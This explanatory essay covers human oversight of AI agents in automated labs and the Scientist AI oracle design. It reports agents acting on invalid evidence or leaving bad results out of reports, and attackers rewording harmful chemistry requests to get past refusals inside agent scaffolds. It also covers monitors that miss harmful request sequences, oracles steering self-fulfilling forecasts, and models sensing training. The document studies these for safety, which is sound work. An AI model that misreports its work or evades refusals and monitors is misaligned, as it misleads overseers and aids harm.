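The researcher has several ways to check the system's claim that one more round will be enough. She could approve each experiment before the robots run it, or approve a plan with limits and let the system work within them. She could watch the run and stop it if something looks wrong, or check only the results at the end. These forms of review take very different amounts of time and catch different mistakes.

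### What each form of review costs

Ginkgo's robots tested 36,000 recipes that GPT-5 had designed. Checking each recipe for one minute would have taken a person 600 hours, or fifteen 40-hour weeks. Checking each of the 480 plates in the main search for ten minutes would have taken 80 hours. Watching robots around the clock for six months would take about 4,400 hours, enough work for four full-time people.

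| Form of review | Time for a project of this size | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | 600 hours at a minute per recipe | Problems that appear only when someone looks at many steps together |
| Approving a plan within limits | Perhaps a few days | Bad choices that stay inside the limits |
| Watching, with the power to stop | About 4,400 hours | Errors that look like normal operation |
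| Checking only the results | A few days to retest the best recipes | Good recipes that an error had ruled out, and any harm done along the way |

Reviewing steps can still be worth the time, because small failure rates add up. If a project has twenty steps, each 98% reliable, all twenty succeed about 67% of the time. A reviewer who catches and fixes half of the mistakes makes each step 99% reliable, and the whole project succeeds about 82% of the time. If she catches and fixes four in five, it succeeds about 92% of the time. Reviewing only the final result leaves the rate at 67%, although it may reveal that the project failed.

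This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they usually aren't. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the result can be too low or too high. A step is more likely to succeed if the earlier ones went well, so multiplying the average rates makes an agent look less reliable than it is. But estimates of each step's reliability tend to be too high, which makes the agent look more reliable than it is. In short chains of questions, the second error was larger.

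Drug research has many chains like this. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, found that leading agents did well at looking up facts and running standard calculations but struggled on drug-discovery tasks with seven or eight dependent steps. The agents sometimes dropped a condition in the original question partway through, or worked on the wrong subject without detecting the error. A person who checked each calculation separately could miss both faults, because the calculation might be correct but answer a different question.

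### How one error feeds the next decision

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that began with an ordinary question about whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Such a mistake can affect which tools the agent calls next and which evidence it uses, so the mistake may be several decisions old by the time anyone reads the conclusion.

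Mistakes made early can ruin more work than those made later. *Mozi* (2026), a paper about a drug-discovery system, gives the example of an agent choosing a version of a protein that plays no part in the disease. Every later search for a molecule that binds to this protein is useless, even if the agent searches perfectly. The paper proposes dividing the work into stages and checking the output of each before the next one starts.

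Some errors are hard to see even at such a checkpoint. Chemistry software often represents a molecule as a line of text, and converting that text to another format can lose which of two mirror-image forms the molecule is. The two forms can act differently in the body, but the new file looks normal. Li and colleagues include this among the faults that an agent should detect and then fix or refer to a person.

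Agents often keep working after a serious error. *SearchAuditor* (2026) studied failed runs by agents that answer difficult questions by searching for information. The agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive mistake, about 45% of their total. They failed to find the evidence they needed in only 23% of these runs. A reviewer who looked in partway through could therefore have prevented a lot of wasted work.

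Laboratories have further problems that nobody can find by reading a plan. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, mixed-up samples and equipment that drifts out of adjustment. The researcher could approve every plate in the eye laboratory and still get useless data because somebody loaded two racks in the wrong order. Control wells with a known outcome would catch this better than another approval step.

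### Problems in the record but not in the report

Many of the mistakes are visible in what the agent wrote as it worked. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 attempts at research tasks, looking for 45 kinds of failure. The most common was recognising a problem but not correcting it, which happened in 82.5% of the attempts. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures.

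*Crucible* (2026) gives two examples from chemistry. In one, an agent planned eight calculations, but its software rejected four. The agent wrote that the remaining results were not enough for the method, filled the gap by scaling a number from another form of the molecule, and submitted an answer twice the correct value. In the other, a tool reported a problem with the chemical formula of the agent's preferred candidate. The agent still ranked that candidate first and the one with the correct formula second.

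Anyone who read those records would have had a good chance of catching the errors, which were hard to spot from the answers alone because the number and the molecule both looked plausible.

Final reports sometimes leave out bad results, but not reliably. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents carried out analyses that included points where the data did not justify going on. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that in 47% of them the agent acted on the invalid evidence at such points, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 61%. The experts also read 32 reports from runs in which the agent had gone wrong. In seventeen, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that had been ruled out. The other fifteen left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute.

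Summary figures can hide errors too. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) tested an agent that used a prediction program to screen 2,009 compounds for a heart risk. The agent chose 402 compounds for measurement and decided which of the 2,009 could skip a laboratory safety test. The researchers compared its choices when the program was working normally and when the program's internal state had changed. One kind of change altered both the measurement list and the decisions about skipping the safety test in six of eight cases. But every swap on the measurement list replaced one risky compound with another. The list contained 351 risky compounds either way, so a reviewer who checked only that total would have missed the fault.

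Reading complete records takes a long time, so some laboratories use AI to help. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes agents that audit other agents' work. These auditors checked 50 claims from each of three research systems against the records. They missed some errors even with the whole record available, because the relevant evidence was hard to find or to tell apart from similar material. Scientists also used the auditors to detect prohibited downloads.

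The full title of Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls validation the new bottleneck in science. If agents produce claims faster than people can check them, laboratories will have to choose which ones people check.

### A night's work within approved limits

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a good example of reviewing a plan instead of each step. Its agent, which used Claude Opus 5, chose measurements within limits approved in advance. Chemists in Toronto prepared 28 wells, most of them to test ways to make a dye. The agent decided the order in which an instrument measured the wells, interpreted the results and chose which measurements to repeat.

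At one point, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. If a person had needed to approve every submission, the instrument would probably have stood idle for much of that time.

Software did the routine checking. The agent made 465 tool calls over the campaign, and the software refused or delayed 12 requests. One came before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act, so the agent posted the request in a shared workspace instead. Most of the others repeated an earlier request or needed an instrument that was busy. The agent never used an unapproved method or exceeded the limit on measurements.

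The agent also identified two wells where the sample had probably failed to transfer, and the chemists confirmed this. Its ranking of the chemicals matched the ranking from a separate analysis.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, however, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, which meant raising the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval step. The change was harmless, and the agent didn't make it on its own initiative, but a limit offers less protection if it can be changed without approval.

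The team also never had to use the emergency stop, so the campaign provides no evidence about how well it works.

The size of the limit on measurements also affected the agent's choices. In simulated campaigns using the same data, the agent usually measured the best well on about its seventh attempt when measurements were scarce. In the one run where it could measure all 28 wells, it worked through them in order and reached the best one on its 21st attempt. The person who sets the limit may therefore influence the search without realising it.

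### AutoDNA and the question of who is in the loop

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a much more ambitious system. The study appeared in Nature on 4 November 2026. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, describes how AutoDNA's agents divide a request into jobs such as searching the literature, choosing chemicals, writing code for the instruments and analysing the results. Later experiments can depend on earlier results. The instruments can position equipment to within micrometres and handle microlitres of liquid.

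In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly, using 11,382 hardware operations. Approving each one would take about 190 hours at one minute per operation. Most were small movements that a sensible reviewer wouldn't want to approve separately, though she would want to know what the whole procedure was for.

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks doubts that the system has enough human oversight. Once someone sets up an operation, he told Nature's reporter, "you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of the scientists who built AutoDNA, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that a person must authorise and ways to monitor and pause an experiment.

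In reply, Chen accepts much of what Lucks asked for, but it is still uncertain whether other laboratories would add these safeguards before giving more people access.

AutoDNA relied on people more than the idea of an autonomous laboratory suggests. Stephen Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, refilled supplies, helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, and the study did not test whether a novice could use the system to do dangerous work.

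AutoDNA runs the code for its instruments in a simulation first, which can catch errors such as an instruction to measure a sample that hasn't been loaded yet. In a commentary on the study, James Zou, the Stanford researcher, wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". Operational safety means that the equipment carries out an experiment correctly and without accidents, while biosecurity means keeping people from using biology to cause harm. A dangerous experiment could pass every operational check if all of its instructions were correct.

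Similarly, the Toronto chemistry system's software checked whether a measurement was within the limits and whether the instrument was free, but not whether an experiment was hazardous. The team suggests adding a separate safety assessment before anyone approves the limits.

### Screening an experiment before it starts

Zou wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. They would check what the experiment would produce, whether the result could be dangerous, and whether the requester has a good reason and permission to do the work. Software can approve routine requests and refuse prohibited ones, but someone with the right expertise has to judge the unclear cases.

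Turner adds that laboratories should control access and record who authorised each experiment. He also thinks they should test the screening on the complete system, with agents able to take actions, because a model that refuses to write about something might still help do it.

The screening has to cover the whole plan. Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SciTrace* that a series of requests can lead to something harmful even if each one looks harmless. Their checker, which judges each tool call together with all the earlier ones, detected 78.8% of the harmful sequences that a step-by-step monitor had missed. The four models they tested are now old, so the figure may not apply to current systems, but the weakness of approving steps one at a time doesn't depend on the model.

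Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested whether models still refuse to help with dangerous science when developers build a scientific agent around them. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside each of five agent systems. In one test, they made each request directly three times and counted a failure if any answer was harmful. In another, an automated attacker kept rewording the request in response to the model's answers.

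| Model | Direct requests: change in failure rate inside the agents | Rewording attack: failures alone | Rewording attack: failures inside the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 points | 56% | 36% to 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 points | 2% | 38% to 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −2 to +18 points | 10% | 28% to 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | −2 to 0 points | 2% | 8% to 30% |

With direct requests, the results depended heavily on the agent system. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of requests by itself, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. Inside STELLA, another of the five agents, no model did worse than it did alone. The newest model, GPT-6 Luna, did no worse inside any of the agents on direct requests, but the rewording attack still worked more often inside all five than on the model alone.

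A language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and no chemist checked whether they would have worked, so the percentages don't measure real danger. Lee and colleagues don't know which part of the agent software caused the change. But the comparison supports Turner's view that a safety test of the model alone is not enough. A laboratory that updates its agent software would need to repeat the tests even if the model stayed the same.

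### Stopping a system that is already running

Watching a system is useful only if people can stop it in time, and stopping the agent does not undo what it has already started. When it is stopped, a robot might have half-filled a plate, or a furnace might be at full heat.

The emergency stop in the Toronto laboratory blocks new requests and keeps the agent from resuming until a person allows it. Operations already in progress stay under the laboratory's control. A laboratory therefore needs a safe way to finish or abandon each operation, as well as a way to stop the model.

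Somebody also has to notice the error. To detect a wrong dose in the eye laboratory, a person would have to compare the results from several plates, because the robots would still appear to be moving normally.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. However, the Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which would probably include those in many closed-loop laboratories.

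A general language model used in the laboratory would not qualify for the exemption, because companies sell it for many other purposes. Its developer therefore has duties under the Act, but these don't include approving a customer's experiments. Laboratory research is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so removing the exemption would not by itself require a person to review every plate.

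US law regulates certain kinds of experiment, whoever designed them, but it has no general rule that a person must approve an experiment chosen by AI. An ethics committee must review most drug trials in people. Institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee, which reviews many of these experiments. Animal safety studies that support an application to the FDA must follow good laboratory practice, which requires a named scientist to direct each study, so an agent could suggest the design but could not serve as the director.

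The eye laboratory would face few of these requirements while it tested approved drugs on ordinary cells. They would matter much more once the researcher wanted to test a drug in animals or people.

DNA synthesis has its own screening rules, but they are limited. In 2024, the White House published a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check the ordered sequences and the customers. This was a condition of funding, not a law covering every buyer. In May 2025, an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.

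Suppliers that screen only orders would also miss any DNA that a laboratory makes with its own equipment, as AutoDNA has done. The 2024 framework did cover companies that make DNA-synthesis machines, but a laboratory like this would still need to screen its own requests.

Laws on advanced AI mostly concern the companies that develop the models. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't set how often a scientist must look at what an agent is doing with a robot.

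### The case for less review

Review takes time, and patients may be waiting. An hour of review before each three-day round of cell tests adds 1.4% to the time the work takes, or about 25 days over five years. If the resulting drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a 25-day delay would lead to almost 700 more deaths.

That estimate holds only if the approvals delay the whole project, the drug works and the reviewers prevent nothing worse than the delay. If reviewing the plates stopped a single error that would have set the project back by a month, it would save more time than it took. The argument against review is stronger when work waits over a weekend for approval or the review almost never changes anything.

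Extra approvals can also make people less careful. Someone who has approved 300 good plates may barely read the next one. The experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent only partly fit this pattern, since they also interrupted the agent more often.

False alarms make human review less reliable. Imagine a screening program that receives 10,000 requests, one of which is dangerous. If it flags that request along with 1% of the harmless ones, a reviewer has to check about 101 requests. After dozens of false alarms, she may start approving flagged requests by habit, including the dangerous one. Making the program more accurate would help her more than telling her to concentrate.

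People can review less without reducing the amount of checking if software does some of it. In the Toronto laboratory, software handled all 12 refusals and delays, and only the missing permission needed a decision from the researcher. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* similarly proposes that scientists set the goals and limits, verify the results and make the decisions with serious consequences, while agents help plan and coordinate the experiments.

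For the eye disease, software could check the doses and controls on ordinary plates. The researcher would approve any new chemical or change to the limits, read a random sample of the agent's records, and have somebody else repeat the test of any drug that reached 80%. She would still miss some mistakes, and she would also need to retest a few of the drugs that failed to catch good ones the system had wrongly dropped.

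## Keeping AI to answers: oracles, tools and the Scientist AI

Human review is meant to limit an agent that is already choosing experiments. A more drastic approach is to build an AI that only answers questions and leaves every action to people.

### Tools and oracles

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting this approach. According to Gwern, he had raised the idea of a "tool AI" in a discussion the year before. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both a tool and an agent use the available data to work out which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user, including what would probably happen along the way and which other actions would also do well.

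Karnofsky's example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but the driver still decides whether to take them. If asked to prevent human suffering, a more powerful tool might produce one plan that kills everyone and another that cures all diseases. A person could then read both and reject the first.

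Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that tool AI would have safety problems of its own. He and a colleague added that AI safety work already included studying options like this. One reader took Yudkowsky to mean that a powerful enough tool would secretly be an agent, because there would be no difference between informing people and manipulating them. The reader objected that this might be true of a few tools but not most.

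Explaining a plan is the difficult part for a tool AI, because a plan to cure a disease could have thousands of consequences and the tool must select which ones to show. If it selects those that give the clearest picture, the person decides whether to go ahead, but if it selects those most likely to get the plan approved, it is acting in the world through that person.

Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied how people could control and use an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky thought his idea was different, because the discussions of oracles he had seen imagined a hostile AI trapped in a box. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also describe the earlier work on oracles as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They would rather train the AI so that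 it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

### A forecast that makes itself true

An oracle with no robots and no internet access still affects the world, because people act on its answers. If it had goals, it could choose answers that served them. Gwern points out that even an oracle rewarded for accuracy might lead its users to ask easy, useless questions, or might change the world in ways that made it easier to predict.

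A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose a company asks an oracle how likely its eye drug is to complete a trial, and investors will see the answer. The trial has an 80% chance of finishing if the investors pay for it and a 10% chance if they don't. They will pay if the forecast is at least 50%.

| Forecast | What the investors do | Chance that the trial finishes | Is the forecast right? |
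|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Refuse to pay | 10% | Yes |
| 30% | Refuse to pay | 10% | No |
| 59% | Pay | 80% | No |
| 80% | Pay | 80% | Yes |

Forecasts of 80% and 10% would both be correct, because the oracle's choice between them decides whether the trial is funded. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A correct forecast p has an average penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for 80% and 0.09 for 10%. An oracle trained to minimise this penalty would therefore do better by forecasting 10% and ending the trial, even though it has no preference about eye drugs.

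In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose asking about a world in which the answer has no effect, for example because somebody deletes it immediately. Suppose the investors would then have a 70% chance of paying, and the trial would have an 80% chance of finishing if they paid and a 10% chance if they didn't. Its overall chance of finishing would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. This is now the only right answer, because investors who never see the forecast can't react to it. An answer of 10% would have an average penalty of 0.48, compared with 0.24 for 59%.

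The drawback is that the answer describes a world slightly different from ours. If the investors later see the 59% forecast, they will pay, and the real chance will rise to 80%. The imaginary world must also be consistent with what the AI knows, since any probability can seem valid if the question contains a contradiction. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the AI should check whether showing the first copy's answer to people would cause harm.

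The 2026 paper takes a different approach. It lets the AI predict the effect of its own answer, then requires the answer to remain correct after people have seen it:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

Here y is the event, x is the context, Q is the AI's prediction, and "do" means somebody releases the number q. In the example, 10% and 80% both satisfy the equation. A separate program, called the scaffold, chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less risk of harm.

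Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once people act on it. Suppose laboratory staff will clean a cabinet if the forecast chance of contamination is at least 50%, and cleaning lowers the real chance from 70% to 10%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then release the forecast with the smallest error. That forecast would be just under 50%, about 20 points too low, and the staff would leave the cabinet dirty. A rule that accounted for harm would give a higher number, so people would have to write the scaffold's rules as carefully as any other goal.

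### How the Scientist AI would look for a cure

The Scientist AI is a design for an oracle that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe a research cycle in which people still run the experiments. For the dying eye cells, the cycle would work like this.

First, a world model generates theories about causes and effects from the existing data. Each theory's weight depends on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. Every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight. A theory three bits longer than its rival therefore starts with one eighth of the rival's weight, and ends up with more weight only if it makes the observed data more than eight times as likely as the rival does.

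Next, an inference machine answers questions by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Suppose the calcium theory has a weight of 0.7 and the energy theory 0.3. A proposed drug has a 2% chance of damaging the liver if the calcium theory is right, and a 40% chance if the energy theory is right. The average is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 13%, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would have answered 2%.

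There are too many possible theories to calculate this average exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it from data that the world model has simulated. The network keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

An experiment generator then proposes tests. It estimates each test's expected information gain from simulated results, much as Kuroki and colleagues' software did for chemical reactions. It picks tests at random, with better odds for those with a higher expected gain, so the researcher would see a range of good options instead of the same one repeatedly.

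Before the researcher sees the proposed experiments, another copy of the Scientist AI estimates how likely each one is to cause harm. If she set the limit for the risk of liver damage at 5%, this check would block a test of the proposed drug in patients. When a safety rule has several reasonable interpretations, the check can block an experiment that breaks only one of them.

Finally, technicians carry out the approved experiments and add the results to the data. The new results change the weights of the theories, and the cycle begins again. People also ran every test in the Robin project. Waiting for people would add little delay when each round of cell tests takes three days, which weakens Gwern's argument for agents in this kind of research.

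### The safety argument of July 2026

An AI that gives only probabilities could still give dishonest ones. LawZero released the 2026 paper on 2 July to explain why its design should make this very unlikely. The argument has two main parts and a theorem.

The first part is about how the AI learns from text. Because training data contain many false claims, as well as fears, ambitions and lies, the developers would record most text as something that somebody said. For example, "A 2019 article claims that drug A protects eye cells" can be true even if drug A does nothing. The AI must separately estimate the probability that drug A protects the cells. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would go into the data as plain facts.

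This distinction is meant to stop the AI from copying people's goals. A language model that continues a letter from someone afraid of dying will write as a frightened person would. The Scientist AI would have to explain why the person wrote the letter, and fear would be part of the explanation. To explain why someone made a claim, it would have to consider whether the claim was true as well as other possible causes, such as the writer's motives.

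In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that such an AI might not report everything it knows but would not lie when it was confident. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. He proposed dividing its answers into true, false and unknown, and treating "unknown" as a reason not to act. People could also ask whether the probability of a future harm lies between, say, 90% and 95%. That question has a definite answer given the data, even though the harm itself is not yet true or false.

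The second part of the argument is that training would use a fixed set of data and would never score the AI on what happened after people used its answers. Developers also couldn't choose between versions of the AI by comparing their effects in the world. The AI could still predict the consequences of its answers, but training would give it no reason to prefer some consequences to others. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Developers could add later observations to the data for a new training run, where the new AI would have to explain them like the rest of the data.

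A guardrail adds some protection by comparing the chance of a harm if the AI answers with the chance if it doesn't. It compares them in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where a rise from 1% to 2% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 51%. The first rise is 0.70 on this scale, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm above a limit even with the guardrail in place:

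chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that could exist before training were sorted into narrow bands by inaccuracy, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

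The proof is short. If the dangerous share is no more than C × R in every band, it can't be more than that overall. The theorem doesn't show that either C or R is small, so how reassuring the bound is depends almost entirely on the reasons for thinking they are.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical messages each, so its guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

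They stress that these numbers are only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, R could be much larger. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has learned that a message can't be harmful if the user seems grateful. That misunderstanding could make it approve all 10,000 messages. R would then be at least 0.001, however many users and messages there were.

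Nobody can currently calculate R or C for a real AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching those with similar accuracy for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that finds none would not prove it.

The argument also covers only harms that require a coordinated pattern of mistakes. The theorem does not rule out a single accidental error about the safe dose of a drug, which could kill a patient.

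### Could training make them common?

Even very rare predictors could become common if training favoured them. Bengio compares dangerous predictors to winning strategies in Go. If only one move in 100 is good and winning takes about 100 good moves, random play would win about once in 10^200 games.

Go also shows why this rarity isn't enough. AlphaGo learned to play well just by predicting human moves, before anyone rewarded it for winning. A network picked at random would almost never play that well. Training made good play far more likely because the human players were trying to win, and the network could predict their moves better by learning how they played.

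The Scientist AI differs from AlphaGo because underestimating harm should make its predictions less accurate, whereas copying good moves made AlphaGo's more accurate. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues require its training to include plenty of questions about harm. C could still be large if the same training that improved other predictions also made the AI worse at recognising danger, but they argue that this would be an unlikely coincidence.

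They offer a fallback argument for readers who don't accept their reasoning about C. If the ideal answers are safe, and enough computing power brings the AI's answers close to them, the AI will eventually become safe. But that doesn't protect anyone from the AI before its answers get that close, and no training run has unlimited computing power.

### Can it tell facts from claims?

The 2026 paper describes what a program for separating facts from claims would have to do, but doesn't provide one. The program would have to process about as much text as a leading language model learns from, and nearly all of that text would count as claims. The AI would get comparatively few plain facts in subjects like politics or medicine, though people would want factual answers about those subjects.

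When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio mentioned that the meaning of the AI's statements could drift. "Drug A is safe" might come to mean "most doctors would say that drug A is safe". He has arguments against this but could not rule it out completely. One test would be to ask the same question in different words and languages and check that the answers agree. Another would use cases where later measurements showed that most doctors were wrong.

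Another member of the audience asked whether an attacker could plant false data. Labelling a planted article as a claim would help, because the AI could conclude that its author was lying. It would help much less if the attacker changed the labelling program or placed the same lie in thousands of apparently independent sources.

### Can training ignore consequences?

This looks like the easiest requirement to meet, since developers write the scoring rules and can leave consequences out of them. Proving that consequences don't affect training indirectly is harder. Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical version of the rule, in which swapping two futures that are equally likely given what happened before should make no difference to training. They acknowledge that this would be difficult to check from an AI's behaviour.

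Their example shows a gap in the rule. A marker moves left or right along a line, and the AI's published forecasts affect which way it goes. An AI that obeyed the rule couldn't keep steering the marker to a chosen spot on the right, because swapping left and right would turn that spot into one on the left. It could still keep steering the marker to the middle, because the swap leaves the middle in the same place.

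Companies could also reintroduce consequences between training runs. Suppose a company trained ten versions according to the rules and then kept developing the one customers liked best. Choosing that version would reward popularity even though no single run did. The rules forbid such choices within a run, but customers across the industry would still be choosing between products.

### Are honest answers safe enough?

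The theorem compares the AI with an ideal predictor that has the same data. That predictor could be wrong without being deceptive, and even its correct answers could together cause harm. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by only 0.01, far below the guardrail's limit of 0.5. If the effects added up, 1,000 answers would raise the log-odds by 10, which could raise the disaster's probability from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues treat safety over the whole series of answers as a separate condition that somebody would have to check.

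People also have to define what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition good enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI safe. They think their design would work with a less perfect definition, because the AI itself isn't trying to get around it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or spread propaganda. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but states that its argument leaves out deliberate misuse. There is a trade-off when misuse is included, because a more accurate AI would also give better answers to someone designing a weapon.

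### When results go back in

Like any question-answering system, the Scientist AI could become part of an agent if people carried out its suggestions and reported the results back to it. In the eye laboratory, a short program could replace those people by sending the suggestions to the robots and returning the results.

The 2026 paper accepts this and proposes putting the goal in the surrounding program, where people can read and change it, instead of leaving it hidden in a neural network. That would help with goals a model picks up by accident, but it would not correct a bad goal that somebody wrote down, such as counting living cells without checking whether they had multiplied. The researcher could at least ask an honest predictor whether a drug was making the cells multiply, but only if she thought of the question.

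A related objection is that choosing informative experiments is already a goal. The experiment generator does rank some experiments above others, and it could raise its expected gain by interfering with whatever measures the results. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest ruling out experiments that interfere in this way and having the AI plan as if its own computations were outside the world it is studying.

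How far ahead the generator plans may matter more. If it plans a hundred experiments at once, it has a reason to seek money and access early. Limiting it to choosing the most informative next experiment would remove much of that reason, because it would gain nothing by acquiring equipment for later ones. However, it would sometimes miss a better sequence of tests.

A goal could also be hidden inside one of the theories. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because scheming would use computing power the AI needs for accurate predictions. They also argue that a more complicated theory starts with less weight. Ten extra bits of instructions would divide its starting weight by 1,024. But any good theory of the world must already describe people and their plans, and a hidden goal that could reuse that description might need few extra bits, so the penalty may be smaller than it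 seems.

### The claim that the predictor can become a safe agent

In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics could support a safe agent. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would choose its actions based on those estimates. The plan in Russell's example, to give people tumours, might have a good chance of finding a cure quickly, but it would have almost no chance of meeting the safety goal, so the agent would choose an ordinary trial instead.

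The July theorem does not cover this agent, and LawZero described agents as a subject of current research when it released the paper. Searching for the best action creates a problem that answering a person's questions does not. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is dangerous but the predictor wrongly rates it as safe and highly effective. A researcher who asks about ten plans has about a one in 10,000 chance of encountering such a plan. An agent that compares a million plans would probably find about ten and rank them near the top.

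The mistakes don't have to be coordinated for this to happen, because the search selects for them. The 2025 paper warns about the same effect in AI that plans with an overconfident model of the world and finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Averaging over many theories should reduce the number of such mistakes. Proving the agent safe would require showing that enough of them were gone, or limiting how hard the agent could search.

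### Cost, timing and results so far

Bengio told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data, so they could keep most of their existing methods. Even so, a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million at the time and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support.

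Critics doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice, and think it may arrive too late because other AI is advancing quickly. Wiblin also asked why the leading companies weren't investing more in it if an honest AI could be more capable too. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. He thinks that even a 1% chance of disaster justifies trying, which is a good reason to fund the research but doesn't make the design more likely to work.

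LawZero's quickest option is to adapt existing language models as guardrails for other companies' agents, which would cost much less than training a Scientist AI from scratch. But the safety argument depends on the AI not having started out as a language model, since a language model may already have learned to imitate people's goals. These guardrails would therefore lack the protection that the theorem is meant to provide.

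No published result shows how well a full Scientist AI would work. The July paper contains no experiments. Of the three papers described on LawZero's *Research*, two explain the idea and the third reports an experiment on existing language models. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model was processing one sentence. Models from three families could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. This somewhat supports Bengio's worry about testing current models, but it isn't evidence that his alternative works.

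A small version would be enough for a first test. Researchers could train a Scientist AI and an ordinary language model on the same data about yeast, including some false claims. They could then compare how often each model repeated the false claims, how accurately each judged the risks of new experiments, and how much each model's experiments revealed.
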